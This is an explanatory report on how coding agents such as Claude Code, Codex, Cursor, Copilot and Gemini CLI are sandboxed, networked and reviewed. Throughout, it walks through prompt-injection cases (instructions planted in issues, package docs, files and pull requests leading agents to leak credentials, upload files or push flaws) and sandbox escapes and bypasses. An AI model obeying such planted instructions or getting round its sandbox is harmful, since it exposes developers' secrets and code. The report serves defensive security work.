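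Data could also leave the sandbox through an approved site. In its autumn 2025 documentation, Anthropic cautioned against allowing broad domains such as GitHub's, because the proxy checked the destination of traffic but not its contents. The malware in the altered Nx packages posted stolen credentials on GitHub. If an agent had installed one of those packages inside Claude Code's sandbox, the malware could still have read many of the developer's credentials. Whether it could have posted them would have depended partly on whether the developer had already allowed GitHub, which many developers use every day.

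Vendors have since added ways to hide particular files. In June 2026, Anthropic introduced a setting that blocks sandboxed commands from reading chosen credential files and secret environment variables (values that a system passes to the programs it starts). By August, Claude Code could also give commands on Linux a stand-in for a credential file (Anthropic, 2026). The proxy replaces the stand-in with the real password when it sends a request to an approved site, so the command can log in without having access to the password. Claude Code has no built-in list of credentials to protect, so users must name each one. Codex now has similar controls, and OpenAI's *Permissions* gives an example profile that limits reading to the project and the files that common developer tools need.

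### Parts of the agent outside the sandbox

Claude Code's sandbox covered shell commands and any programs they started. Claude Code's built-in tools for reading and editing files followed its permission rules instead. Hooks and local MCP servers ran outside the sandbox with the user's full access, so none of the limits on files and websites that the user had set for commands applied to a malicious MCP server. In October 2025, Anthropic suggested using its open-source sandbox software to contain an MCP server separately.

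The sandbox would not have stopped the flaw in which Claude Code ran a project's hook before asking whether the user trusted the folder. The harness started the hook directly, so the sandbox's rules for the model's commands did not apply.

Developers could avoid these gaps by putting the whole agent inside a container, a virtual machine or Anthropic's sandbox software. Gemini CLI's sandbox similarly contained the whole program instead of individual commands. Its default profile left the network on, perhaps because the program had to contact Google's model. A sandbox that contains only the commands can block their network access without cutting the agent off from its model, but every other part of the agent then needs its own protection.

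### When a sandbox could not start

Many developers work in containers, where a sandbox may not work. Codex's Linux sandbox needed Landlock and seccomp, which some containers did not make available. OpenAI recommended setting up the container to provide the necessary isolation, then turning off Codex's sandbox inside it. This works if the container is strict, but one set up for convenience may share private folders with the computer or have unrestricted internet access. Turning off the sandbox would then remove the only firm limits on Codex.

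Claude Code had a weaker version of its Linux sandbox for use inside containers. Anthropic warned that this option considerably reduced security and should be used only if something else enforced isolation. It also warned against giving sandboxed commands access to the service that manages Docker containers, since that would effectively give them control of the whole computer.

Bubblewrap can fail outside containers too. The default security policy in Ubuntu 24.04, a popular version of Linux, prevents it from creating the isolated environment it needs. According to Claude Code's documentation from May 2026, if the sandbox cannot start, Claude Code by default shows a warning and runs commands without it, under the usual permission rules. Organisations can instead configure Claude Code not to start without the sandbox. Turning the sandbox on in the settings does not guarantee that it is running,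 so a company that requires one needs to check.

### Files that other programs use later

A sandbox limits a command while it runs, but the files the command writes remain afterwards. If the developer later runs the shop's tests from an ordinary terminal, any code the agent added to them runs with the developer's full access. An attacker who has hijacked the agent can wait for the developer to do this.

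Some files in a project are especially useful to an attacker because other programs run or load them automatically. They include the agent's and editor's settings and Git hooks, which are commands that the version-control program Git runs at certain points, such as before saving a commit. The IDEsaster attacks relied on editors automatically responding to changes in such files, so a sandbox that left the files writable would not have prevented the attacks.

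Even inside the working directory, Claude Code now blocks sandboxed commands from changing certain files, including its own settings, the project's MCP configuration, editor settings and Git hooks. Codex keeps the folders that hold Git's data and Codex's project settings read-only, according to a digest of its documentation on Mintlify. Cursor 2.0 had a separate option to let the agent write Git data without approval.

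The project's own code has to stay writable, and Anthropic acknowledges that a sandbox does not protect it. Someone still has to check the agent's changes before running them elsewhere.

### Leaving the sandbox

Strict limits also block legitimate work. One user complained in *Cursor 2.0 Sandbox Deliberately Breaking SSH/SCP in Agent* that the agent could no longer log in to other machines or copy files to them, and asked for a way to opt out. Claude Code's sandbox does not work with Docker, and most database programs cannot connect from inside it because they do not use the proxy. If the shop's tests need a database, the developer may have to run them outside the sandbox.

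Vendors therefore let some commands run outside the sandbox, which again raised the problem of who should approve them. When a command fails inside Claude Code's sandbox, the model can ask to rerun it outside. Anthropic points out that an injected instruction or a tired user's approval could let a harmful command run outside the sandbox this way. In current versions, a saved rule that allows the command also allows the second attempt, so the user may not see a prompt. Users can turn off these retries, though they may then have to run some commands themselves.

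Researchers in 2026 also found flaws that let code escape the sandboxes themselves. Rapid7's *CVE-2026-50548* lists one such flaw in Cursor's sandbox as fixed in version 3.0. Anthropic reports that the standard isolation tools in its products have held up well, and that the failures were in the software it had built around them. This is a reason to use established tools such as Seatbelt and bubblewrap, but each vendor still has to write the code that decides when to apply them and what to allow.

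### How the defaults have changed

Codex still runs commands in a sandbox by default, with the network off and writing limited to the workspace, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*. The default now covers Windows too, according to the GPT-5.3-Codex system card. In *Sandbox*, OpenAI asks Linux users to install bubblewrap, and Codex warns them at startup if bubblewrap is missing or cannot create the isolation Codex needs.

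Cursor has extended its sandbox to Linux and Windows, according to Plushcap's *Implementing a secure sandbox for local agents*, which summarizes Cursor's own account. Cursor 2.5 let users choose which sites sandboxed commands could reach, so those who needed only a package registry no longer had to give the agent access to the whole internet. Companies could set the list of allowed sites for all their developers.

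Gemini CLI's sandbox was still optional in August 2026, and its default Seatbelt profile still allowed network access. But Google had added a native Windows sandbox and a way to grant a single command extra access. Google's *Sandboxing in Gemini CLI* uses npm as an example. If npm needs the network or another folder, Gemini CLI prompts the user for that permission and applies it only to that run. The command stays in the sandbox, whereas Codex in October 2025 ran approved commands outside it.

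Claude Code's sandbox also remains off by default in late 2026, and it still doesn't run on Windows outside the built-in Linux environment. Auto mode is now the default. Anthropic has described it as a layer of protection inside a sandbox, "not a substitute for one", but users who keep the default settings have auto mode without the sandbox.

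## How did cloud and CI agents limit the damage they could do?

An agent on a vendor's machine cannot reach the files on its user's laptop, but it still has the user's code, often some passwords, and sometimes an internet connection. By the end of October 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic and GitHub all offered ways to restrict which addresses their cloud agents could contact, and Anthropic and GitHub also restricted where the agent could send code. Researchers had found much weaker limits in Google's Jules and Cognition's Devin. How safe an agent was in a CI job depended largely on how the project had set up the job. In December 2025, a security company reported that some projects let text from strangers reach an agent that held a powerful credential.

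### What a cloud machine leaves exposed

Permission prompts matter less in the cloud, because if the online shop's agent deletes everything on its cloud machine, the developer can start another machine. Willison tried Anthropic's cloud product before its release and judged in *Claude Code for web* (2025) that it was the ordinary terminal program running in a container with the prompts turned off.

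A disposable machine does not protect the source code, the repository or any credential the task needs, such as the password for a test database, so the vendors had to add other limits.

### Codex: secrets first, then the agent

Codex cloud ran each task in two phases. First, a setup script with full internet access installed the packages the project needed. Then the agent took over, by default without internet access. OpenAI began letting users change that default on 3 June 2025. According to OpenAI's *Agent internet access*, users can start from an empty allowlist, choose a ready-made list called "Common dependencies", or allow every site. They can also block the types of web request normally used to send data and allow only those meant for fetching it.

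According to OpenAI's 2026 documentation, Codex also makes secrets available only during setup and removes them before the agent starts. If the agent later read an injected instruction, it would have neither those secrets nor, by default, an open network connection. However, the agent can't run tests that need those secrets.

The setup phase has access to both the secrets and the internet, so a malicious package installed then could steal the secrets without using the model, much as the altered Nx packages stole credentials with ordinary code.

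### Copilot: a firewall and a separate branch

GitHub released Copilot coding agent to all paying Copilot customers on 25 September 2025. The agent ran on GitHub Actions, which also runs CI jobs, behind a firewall that was on by default. The firewall let Copilot reach the addresses it needed to work with GitHub and download packages. According to GitHub's *Customizing or disabling the firewall for Copilot coding agent*, when the firewall blocked a request, Copilot added a warning to the pull request with the address and the command responsible. A reviewer could therefore learn of a failed attempt to send data out.

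From July, administrators could also use a repository's settings page to add addresses, drop the recommended list or turn off the firewall, according to GitHub's *Configure internet access for Copilot coding agent* (2025).

GitHub also said in November 2025 that its Copilot agent could open pull requests but could not commit to the default branch, which normally holds the project's main version. GitHub said it did not automatically give the agent the project's CI secrets, and that it revoked the agent's GitHub token when the session ended. According to documentation from 2026, Copilot can push to only one branch per task and cannot run Git's push command itself.

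GitHub also restricted whose instructions reached Copilot. Only people with write access to a repository could assign it an issue, and it read comments only from them. GitHub also tried to remove invisible text from issues, because such text could hide instructions from maintainers. But a visible instruction could still get through if a maintainer assigned Copilot a stranger's issue without reading it closely.

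GitHub deliberately let traffic to MCP servers bypass the firewall to make the agent easier to use. In its August 2026 documentation, GitHub says the firewall covers only processes that the agent starts through its shell tool, so it does not cover MCP servers or setup steps. GitHub also warns that sophisticated attacks may get around the firewall and that customers should not treat it as a complete defence.

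### One push from Claude Code on the web

Anthropic focused on the credentials. Suppose the shop's developer asks Claude Code on the web to fix the discount bug. The agent reads a package's documentation, starts following an instruction injected there, and then tries to push code to GitHub.

The developer's real GitHub token stays outside the sandbox. Git has only a limited credential, which it sends with the change to a proxy that Anthropic runs outside the sandbox. The proxy checks the credential, the repository and the branch, and if all three pass, it attaches the real token and forwards the change to GitHub.

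| What the hijacked session tries to do | What happens |
|---|---|
| Read the shop's source code | It succeeds, because the code is on the machine |
| Add a flaw to the discount code and push it to the session's branch | It succeeds, because the proxy checks where the change is going, not whether the code is safe |
| Push to the main branch | The proxy refuses |
| Push to a repository outside the session | The proxy refuses |
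| Copy the developer's GitHub token or signing key | It fails, because neither is on the machine |
| Send the source code to a website | It depends on the network setting |

On a laptop, a hijacked agent might find a token that gives access to every repository the developer can use. After the Nx theft, attackers used such tokens to expose thousands of private repositories. In Anthropic's design, the attacker could reach only the repositories in the session, and any flaw would be on a separate branch, where a reviewer might catch it before the merge.

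A push can also leak data. If the shop's repository is public, anyone can read what the agent writes to its branch, including a password it found on the machine. Turning the network off does not prevent this, because GitHub traffic goes through a separate proxy regardless of the network setting, according to Anthropic's *Configure cloud environments*.

Users could also undo the protection by entering a GitHub token in the environment's settings. According to that page, the token reaches the machine unchanged, and any command can read it. In July 2026, Anthropic still had no dedicated store for secrets in cloud sessions and told users not to put credentials in the settings. By late November it had extended the proxy's approach to other services. Anthropic now keeps the keys that users add as "network secrets" outside the sandbox and attaches them to requests once the requests leave the session.

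Anthropic made the product, now called cloud sessions, generally available on 23 September 2026. Organisations can now run the sessions on their own infrastructure, but they then have to provide the isolation and Git credentials themselves.

### Jules and Devin

Jules and Devin also ran in the cloud, but Rehberger's August 2025 reports describe few obstacles to sending data out. Jules had unrestricted outgoing internet access, so an attacker who got an instruction into its conversation could take remote control of its machine. An injected instruction could make Devin leak secrets through its browser and its shell, or open its machine to connections from the internet.

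Willison suspected that vendors had left many of the flaws in Rehberger's series unfixed because fixing them would have made the tools far less useful.

Unrestricted internet access is reasonable when there is nothing to steal. When Willison tested Claude Code on the web by having it compare two public software libraries, he let it connect to any address because the task involved no secrets or private code. The risk is much greater with a company's private code. As of July 2026, Jules still ran code on a machine with internet access, and Google advised users to take the same precautions as on a public or shared computer.

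### An approved address allows everything behind it

An agent that can contact a site on its allowlist can use everything the site offers. Some sites, such as GitHub and Hugging Face, accept uploads and host material from strangers. Anthropic used to think of an allowlist as a filter on destinations but now calls it a "capability grant".

Codex's "Common dependencies" list of approved domains had 71 entries in June 2025, when Willison warned in *Codex agent internet access* (2025) that any of them might provide an unexpected way to leak data. In August, Rehberger reported one that did. It was used by a cloud hosting service where anyone could rent a server, so an attacker could put their own server at an approved address and use it to control a hijacked Codex session.

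Only users who had turned on internet access and allowed that domain were exposed. The problem may have lasted for those users. The security company PromptArmor warns in its guide *Configuring Codex securely across every platform and use case*, which was online in May 2026, that attacks researchers had demonstrated through the list still worked.

Willison also worried about the list of trusted sites in Claude Code on the web, which had dozens of entries at launch. By July 2026 the list had well over a hundred, including large parts of the major cloud platforms.

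Data can leak even if an agent's allowlist contains only one destination. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for general office work, runs code in a virtual machine on the user's computer and has to contact Anthropic's API, the service through which programs use Claude. In 2026, Anthropic described how an outside researcher had used this connection to extract files. A malicious file in the user's folder contained hidden instructions and a key to an account that the attacker controlled. Claude followed the instructions and uploaded the user's other files to that account. The allowlist let the upload through because it was going to Anthropic.

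Anthropic fixed this with a proxy inside the virtual machine that rejects any API request without the session's own token, so the attacker's key no longer works there. Anthropic could not make this check on its servers because a request from Cowork looks the same there as one from any other customer's program. The proxy also blocks some request headers that could have made Anthropic's servers fetch material for the agent.

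The fix narrows what the agent can do at an approved address. Codex's option to block requests that send data is meant to do something similar, but an agent can still leak private data by including it in an address it fetches, as in the image leaks from Cursor. GitHub's firewall can limit access to one part of a site, such as a single project's packages. For each of these options, someone has to work out what the agent needs from a site, which takes more effort than approving the whole site.

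Claude Code on the web also depends on Anthropic's API. Anthropic says that Claude Code can still contact the API with the network off, and that this "may allow data to exit the VM" (virtual machine). Willison was less cautious, writing in October 2025 that users who chose no network access had "nothing to worry about".

### Strangers' text in CI jobs

The programs in a CI job normally share its credentials. GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026) explains that every process in a GitHub Actions job can by default read the secrets stored in the job's environment variables and configuration files. This is convenient for ordinary scripts, whose actions are set in advance, but risky for an agent, which decides what to do while the job is running.

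Suppose the online shop's code is public and the shop uses an agent to label new issues. Each new issue starts a job that copies the issue's title and text into the agent's prompt. The agent only has to add a label, but the job's token also lets it rewrite issues and change code. A stranger can open an issue that contains an instruction, and the agent may use that token to carry it out before anyone at the shop has read the issue.

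The security company Aikido found this weakness in real projects and named it PromptPwnd. Daelman writes in *PromptPwnd* that the vulnerable jobs put untrusted text into an agent's prompt, gave the agent a powerful credential and let it use tools that could misuse or reveal it. These jobs used Gemini CLI, Claude Code, Codex or GitHub's AI Inference, and at least five Fortune 500 companies had vulnerable jobs.

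Google's repository for Gemini CLI was among the affected projects. Its job for sorting issues had access to several credentials, including one for Google Cloud. When Aikido reproduced the attack on a private copy of the repository with test credentials, the agent published those credentials in the text of an issue. Google fixed the job within four days of Aikido's report.

Aikido has not shown how common the weakness was. It did not say how many projects it had examined, and it had confirmed a working attack in only some of them. It also sells a product that scans for the problem. CyberScoop's *More evidence your AI agents can be turned against you* reports that Aikido was withholding some evidence while it worked with affected companies. Robbes and colleagues had counted the workflow files named after Claude, but had not counted how many of those files strangers could trigger. Google's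 quick fix is better evidence that the danger was real, because Google makes one of the agents and had still set up its own job unsafely.

The PromptPwnd report came out after October 2025, but the general danger was already publicly known. In August, the Nx attackers used a flaw in a CI job to steal the project's publishing token, and exploiting that flaw did not require an agent.

### Limiting the token and the trigger

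By default, the standard GitHub jobs for Claude Code and Codex ran only if the person who triggered them had write access to the repository. A project could turn this check off, perhaps to let the agent answer questions from the public. Daelman calls doing so in Claude Code "extremely dangerous", because in Aikido's tests an attacker who could trigger such a job could almost always obtain a privileged GitHub token. Codex also removed the agent's administrator rights on the machine by default, so a project using it had to weaken both settings before it was vulnerable.

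Daelman advises projects to keep untrusted text out of prompts. This isn't enough by itself, because Claude Code could also leak the token after fetching the text with its own tools. So Daelman also recommends giving agents fewer tools, particularly for writing to issues and pull requests, and checking an agent's output before running any of it. Projects can restrict the IP addresses from which a GitHub token works, which makes a stolen token less useful.

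GitHub took this further in Agentic Workflows, its system for running agents inside GitHub Actions. GitHub designed it on the assumption that an agent will try to read, change and send things it should not. The agent runs in a container without any secrets. A proxy holds the credential for the language model, and a separate gateway holds those for MCP servers. The agent needs compilers and other tools for coding, so it gets a mostly read-only view of the machine's files, with some folders hidden.

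The agent can read from GitHub but cannot write to it directly. It proposes changes, which wait until it has finished. Ordinary program code then discards any type of change the project has not allowed, limits how many changes can go through, such as three pull requests per run, and removes secrets and unwanted links. If the shop allowed its issue-sorting agent only to add a label, a stranger's instruction could at worst produce a wrong label. An agent allowed to open pull requests could still propose harmful code, which a human reviewer would have to notice.

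Cloud agents can also trigger CI jobs. By default, GitHub does not run a project's jobs on Copilot's code until someone with write access approves, though projects can now turn off this requirement. Claude Code's cloud sessions have since gained an auto-fix feature that responds to review comments and failed tests. It posts replies from the user's GitHub account, so a reply that triggers a job would pass a check that the sender is authorised. Anthropic advises users to consider leaving auto-fix off in repositories where a comment can start a privileged job, such as one that changes live systems.

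## Who checked an agent's code before it was merged?

In October 2025, the developer who had started an agent was usually the first person to see its code and sometimes the only one. Projects could add automated tests, a security scanner, an AI reviewer and a second person's approval. Passing tests was weak evidence that code was secure, since about half or more of the agents' working code was insecure on benchmarks built from past security flaws. AI reviewers found real bugs but missed many others, and it is unclear how much using a different model for the review helps.

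### From first edit to merge

Suppose the online shop's developer asks an agent for a page where customers can look up an order by its number. The agent writes code that finds and displays the order but never checks that it belongs to the customer asking. Any customer could therefore read a stranger's name and address.

The agent tests the page by looking up a customer's own order, and the test passes. The same model wrote the code and the test, so a case it overlooked in one is likely to be missing from the other. The developer then reads the changes, where every line is correct but a necessary one is missing.

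Next, the agent opens a pull request, and the project's CI jobs run the older tests, which show that the new page has not broken the checkout. The project may also use static analysis, which searches code for known dangerous patterns without running it. The order page contains none, and the scanner has no rule that orders are private. An AI reviewer might infer that rule from the rest of the code and leave a comment. Finally, a human approver decides whether to accept the change.

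| Check | What it can catch | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's own tests | Crashes and wrong results | Cases the model did not think of |
| The user reading the changes | Work that differs from the request | Missing safeguards, and details in a long change |
| Static analysis | Known insecure patterns | Flaws that depend on what the program is for |
| AI reviewer | Logic errors and some security flaws | Rules that nobody wrote down |
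| Human approver | Poor design and broken unwritten rules | Anything they don't have time to read |

The order page works but is insecure, and tests are much better at finding code that does not work. An attacker may also have hijacked the agent and told it to leave out the check. The reviewer would then see the same code, but the attacker could have chosen a flaw that the project's checks were likely to miss.

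### What the vendors offered in October 2025

According to GitHub's documentation from July 2025, a person who assigned an issue to Copilot, GitHub's coding agent, could not approve the resulting pull request. This rule applied only in projects that required approvals, where it stopped one developer from requesting a change and approving it without anyone else reading it.

CI jobs ran on Copilot's code only after a person approved them, so somebody had to look at the code before seeing the project's own test results. GitHub acknowledged in *Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows* (2026) that the wait for approval slowed developers down.

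OpenAI trained GPT-5-Codex to review code as well as write it. Once a team turned the feature on for a repository, Codex reviewed each pull request when its author marked it as ready. It compared the pull request's stated purpose with the changes, examined how they affected the rest of the codebase, and ran code and tests. A developer could ask it to focus on security, for example, and then have it make the corrections it recommended.

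Comparing a change with its stated purpose can show that the change does too little or too much. The comparison would help less with the order page if the stated purpose were only to let customers look up orders by number, because the code does exactly that.

OpenAI said that Codex reviewed the vast majority of the company's own pull requests and caught hundreds of issues a day, often before a person had started reviewing. It still recommended Codex as "an additional reviewer—not a replacement for human reviews".

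Anthropic's reviewer dealt only with security. *Automate security reviews with Claude Code* (2025), published on 6 August, introduced the /security-review command, which developers could run before committing code, and a GitHub job that reviewed every new pull request. Both looked for common problems such as faulty login checks, unsafe handling of data and vulnerable dependencies. Anthropic described two flaws that the job had caught in the company's own code before release, one of which would have let an outsider run code through an internal tool meant to accept only local connections. Anthropic's *Automated Security Reviews in Claude Code* advises users to review code manually as well.

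Cursor's reviewer, Bugbot, came out of beta in July 2025. It looked for logic errors, unusual cases that the code did not handle, and security problems. According to *Cursor’s BugBot improves vibe debugging*, Bugbot had reviewed over a million pull requests during the beta.

### How often models chose insecure code

The security company Veracode tested more than 100 models in 2025 and found that they wrote insecure code in 45% of tasks. The benchmark had 80 tasks, five for each combination of four programming languages and four kinds of flaw. Each task was a single function with a part missing and a comment describing what that part should do. The missing part could always be written securely or insecurely, and the prompt did not mention security.

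Veracode's *October 2025 GenAI Code Security Report Update* (2025) found that GPT-5 wrote secure code in 70% of the tasks and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 50%, slightly less than Claude Sonnet 4's 53%. GPT-5 Mini did best, at 72%. OpenAI's reasoning models did better than GPT-5-chat, which doesn't reason before answering and scored 52%. Veracode suggests that the reasoning works like an internal code review.

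These averages combine very different results for different flaws. Models chose a safe method of encryption more than 85% of the time, but they prevented cross-site scripting, in which text from one visitor runs as code in another visitor's browser, less than 14% of the time. They prevented log injection, in which an attacker's text can add false entries to a program's records, about 12% of the time. A benchmark with a larger share of encryption tasks would have produced a higher average.

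Preventing the last two flaws requires knowing which data comes from outsiders, and Veracode says models cannot reliably tell without a lot of context. Each task in its test gave the model only one function. A coding agent can search the rest of the project to find where the data comes from, so it might do better than the same model did in this test.

Veracode sells security scanning, so it benefits if people worry about generated code. It also used its own scanner to decide which code was secure. It did not test whether the code worked, but it checked a small sample by hand and found that code rarely passed the scan only because it failed to do the task.

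In July 2026, Veracode's *LLMs Are Getting Smarter, But Not Safer* reported that the code models wrote was secure 56% of the time on average, almost the same as the year before. The best model, GPT-5.5, reached 68%. Veracode again tested models on their own, without the tools and reviews used with an agent.

### How often agents' working code was insecure

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Is Vibe Coding Safe?*, tested complete agents. Their benchmark, SusVibes, now has 186 tasks from open-source Python projects. In each project, a developer had written a feature with a security flaw that the project later fixed. The researchers removed the feature and asked an agent to write it again from a description that did not mention the flaw. The agent received only a general reminder to consider security. Separate sets of tests checked whether the feature worked and whether it was secure.

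SWE-agent, an open-source harness, did best with Claude 4 Sonnet. It produced working code for 57.0% of the tasks, but code that was both working and secure for only 11.8%. In one task, the agent rewrote a function that checks passwords in Django. The function returned the right results, so a developer who only tried logging in would not have noticed that an attacker could time its responses to learn which usernames existed.

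More specific warnings helped only a little. When the researchers told the agent which type of flaw to avoid, the share of code that both worked and was secure rose to 15.1%. When they had the agent list the likely flaws first, that share reached 14.5%, but the share of working code fell from 57.0% to 50.0%.

*SecureVibeBench* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on 105 tasks from C and C++ projects, where memory errors are a common source of security flaws. Each task recreated a project as it stood just before a developer introduced a flaw. SWE-agent with Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the highest share of solutions that both worked and had no detected flaws, at 23.8%, while 46.7% of its solutions worked. Claude Code and Codex produced working code at least as often, but their code was not notably more secure.

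The security company Endor Labs has since run newer models on SusVibes tasks. In *Fable 5.1 takes the top spot*, Compagna (2026) reports that Claude Code with Claude Fable 5.1 produced working code for 87.2% of them and secure, working code for 37.4%. These figures exclude solutions that the model appeared to have memorised. Including them would have raised the second figure to 41.3%. Endor Labs also left out tasks whose security tests it considered unfairly strict, so its scores are not directly comparable with the original SusVibes scores.

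| Benchmark | Agent and model | Working | Working and secure | Insecure share of working code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SusVibes | SWE-agent, Claude 4 Sonnet | 57.0% | 11.8% | 79% |
| SusVibes | Claude Code, Claude 4 Sonnet | 41.4% | 5.9% | 86% |
| SecureVibeBench | SWE-agent, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 46.7% | 23.8% | 49% |
| SusVibes, Endor Labs | Claude Code, Claude Fable 5.1 | 87.2% | 37.4% | 57% |

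Both benchmarks consist of tasks for which a person had already written insecure code, so the last column does not measure the share of all agent-written code that is insecure. It also does not show that agents write less secure code than people, since the original developers would have scored zero for security. Agents often made mistakes in places where people had made them too, and tests of whether the code worked did not reveal these mistakes.

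Agents seem to do much better on ordinary work. In April 2026, Amplifying, which studies the choices coding agents make, had Claude Code and Codex build the same kind of web application in 12 sessions. Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6 met 84.7% of the most important security requirements, and Codex with GPT-5.4 met 83.3%. The web framework mattered more than the agent: applications built with FastAPI scored 92 to 96%, and those built with Next.js scored 73 to 75%. The study was small and its models were newer than those of October 2025, but many real projects are more like its task than like a list of past security failures.

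### What automated reviewers caught

Static analysis can raise many false alarms. Chen and colleagues scanned the agents' code for new flaws with Semgrep, a static analysis scanner, then examined 120 of the flagged pieces by hand. They found that 11.4% were definitely vulnerable, 39.0% could be dangerous under certain conditions, and 49.6% were not vulnerable. A team that sees this many false alarms may start to ignore the scanner.

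AI reviewers can consider more context, but they could still miss serious problems. *GitHub's Copilot Code Review* (Amro and Alalfi, 2025) tested Copilot's reviewer on code samples with known vulnerabilities from a range of open-source projects. The reviewer frequently missed critical flaws, including cross-site scripting and SQL injection, and commented mostly on minor issues such as style and spelling. The study came out in September 2025, so by October Copilot's customers had reason not to rely on its reviewer for security. The study did not test the Codex, Claude Code or Cursor reviewers.

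Cursor measured how often developers acted on Bugbot's comments. Michael Zhao, in *Bugbot now self-improves with learned rules*, reports that when Bugbot launched in July 2025, developers had fixed 52% of the bugs it reported by the time they merged the pull request. Cursor treats the rest as false alarms, though a developer can also ignore a correct warning or act on a mistaken one. Cursor says that Bugbot reported an average of 0.4 bugs per review at launch, so 100 reviews led to about 20 fixes. By January 2026, improvements had raised the number of fixes per 100 reviews to about 50.

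In a later comparison on public repositories, Cursor reported that 78% of Bugbot's comments led to a fix, compared with 47% of Copilot's and 45% of Codex's. Cursor ran the comparison itself and used a language model to judge whether developers had dealt with each comment.

OpenAI had experienced engineers rate Codex's review comments on recent changes to popular open-source projects. It found that GPT-5-Codex was less likely to make incorrect or unimportant comments. Like Cursor's figures, this measures how useful the comments were but not how many bugs the reviewer missed. A reviewer could score 100% on either measure while missing most bugs.

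The strongest argument for AI review is that it can find mistakes people overlook. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026) describes a 2024 study by McAleese and colleagues in which models trained to criticise code caught more bugs than people working without AI. On code with naturally occurring mistakes, people preferred the models' criticisms to human ones in 63% of cases. The models found errors in training data that people had rated flawless. They also reported bugs that did not exist, but a person working with a model did so less often than the model alone.

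This supports having an AI reviewer go first and a person judge its comments. The AI can read every change, including those that a busy colleague would skim. But a review that finds nothing is weak evidence that the code is safe, and it could do harm if it leads the human reviewer to look less closely.

### Does the same model miss the same faults?

The value of a second reviewer depends on whether it makes different mistakes from the first. If two reviewers miss flaws independently, the chance that both miss a particular flaw is:

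P = m₁ × m₂

Here m₁ and m₂ are the shares of flaws that each reviewer misses. If each misses 40%, independently of the other, together they miss 16%. But if they always miss the same flaws, together they still miss 40%.

*The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) hypothesizes that a writer and a reviewer from the same model family are closer to the second case because they share a design and training data. It adds that a reviewer with no separate specification can only check the code against itself. For the order page, a written requirement that customers may see only their own orders would help any reviewer, but a description written by the agent might not, because it could repeat the agent's misunderstanding.

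Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, had one model write solutions to 116 programming puzzles of medium or high difficulty. A second model, which could not run the code, either kept each solution or replaced it with a corrected one.

| Writer | Reviewer | Solved before review | Solved after review | Solutions fixed | Solutions broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 71.6% | 89.7% | 26 | 5 |
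| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | 71.6% | 84.5% | 21 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.4% | 91.4% | 3 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | 91.4% | 82.8% | 3 | 13 |

GPT-5.5 fixed 21 of its own 33 failed solutions, so a model does not always miss its own mistakes. Some of those fixes may have been luck, since a model can fail a puzzle once and solve it on a second try. Claude fixed 26 of the same 33, but GPT-5.5 made Claude's solutions worse when it reviewed them. On these puzzles, the reviewer's ability seems to have mattered more than whether it had written the solution itself.

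Having Claude review GPT-5.5's solutions also raised the total cost to about 44 cents per puzzle, while Claude alone solved slightly more puzzles for about 23 cents. The results may not carry over to ordinary code review, where the reviewer usually comments and the author decides what to change, so a reviewer's mistake does less damage than it would if the reviewer rewrote the code.

*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) found more support for mixing models. It used 30 items written by Claude Opus 4.6, each with five planted errors. A third of the items were code, and the rest were tutorials and presentation scripts. Two separate reviews by Claude found 42.7% of the errors, while one by Claude and one by another company's model found 56.7%. Two Claude reviews also overlapped more in what they found than reviews by different models did.

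However, the mixed pair was not significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so GPT-5.4 may simply have been the better reviewer. On the code items alone, Claude did better than the other models at reviewing its own work. Song also could not verify the records of the Claude reviews, which did not include the model's original output. Even the mixed pair missed more than 40% of the errors.

Song also cites an analysis by Kim and colleagues of more than 350 language models. On one set of tests, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, and larger, more accurate models made more similar errors. Most of the questions were multiple choice, so this is only indirect evidence about code review, but it suggests that a reviewer model from a different company may still make the same mistakes as the model that wrote the code.

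### Code that an attacker has changed

An AI reviewer reads the code and comments in a pull request, so an attacker can plant instructions for it there. Anthropic warns in the README for its security review job that the job is "not hardened against prompt injection attacks" and should review only trusted pull requests. Anthropic recommends requiring a maintainer's approval before the job runs on an outsider's changes. The job is therefore better suited to finding colleagues' mistakes than to screening code from strangers.

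An attacker can also subscribe to a commercial reviewer, submit a harmful change to it in private and revise the change until the reviewer reports no problems. The same applies to many scanners. It is harder to test a change this way against a human approver who knows the project, but that person could still miss a small flaw in a long change.

The Amazon Q and Nx attackers bypassed code review by using credentials from the projects' build and release systems. Projects therefore also needed to limit who could change the main branch or publish a release.

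### The work left for people

People catch problems that tests miss. In METR's study, maintainers would have rejected about half of the agents' patches that passed the tests. But agents gave people more to review. Chen and Stratton found that reviews took longer after firms adopted agents. Russo found that most merged agent pull requests in popular projects were merged within six minutes, which leaves little time to check, for example, which users can see an order.

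Vendors presented AI review as a way to relieve this pressure. Cursor quotes a manager at the software company Rippling who said Bugbot saved 40% of the time spent on code reviews, and one at Discord who said it found real bugs after a person had approved the code. Cursor chose these customers' impressions for its marketing, and METR's first trial showed that developers can badly misjudge how much time they save. An AI reviewer could also add work if people have to check many false alarms.

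GitHub has since allowed an AI review to replace a required human approval. GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026), published on 1 September, says that every Copilot review now includes an opinion on whether the change is ready for approval. Administrators can also let Copilot give approvals that count towards the number a project requires. This option is off by default, and any new commit cancels Copilot's approval, as it would a person's.

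In a project that requires one approval, a change could then reach the main version without a second person reading it. Administrators can restrict Copilot's approvals to certain files. For example, the online shop could let Copilot approve changes to the help pages but require a person to approve changes to anything that handles customers' orders.

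## When did a reported problem count as a vulnerability, and how did vendors respond?

Vendors and researchers agreed that a coding agent should not run a project's code before the user can refuse, but they disagreed about much of what could happen after the user said yes. In the summer of 2025, several vendors fixed reported flaws within about six weeks, while Cognition did not substantively answer three reports about Devin for more than 120 days. The disagreement continued in 2026, when Anthropic, OpenAI and Google declined to treat a weakness in persistent folder trust as a bug.

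### The same action in two projects

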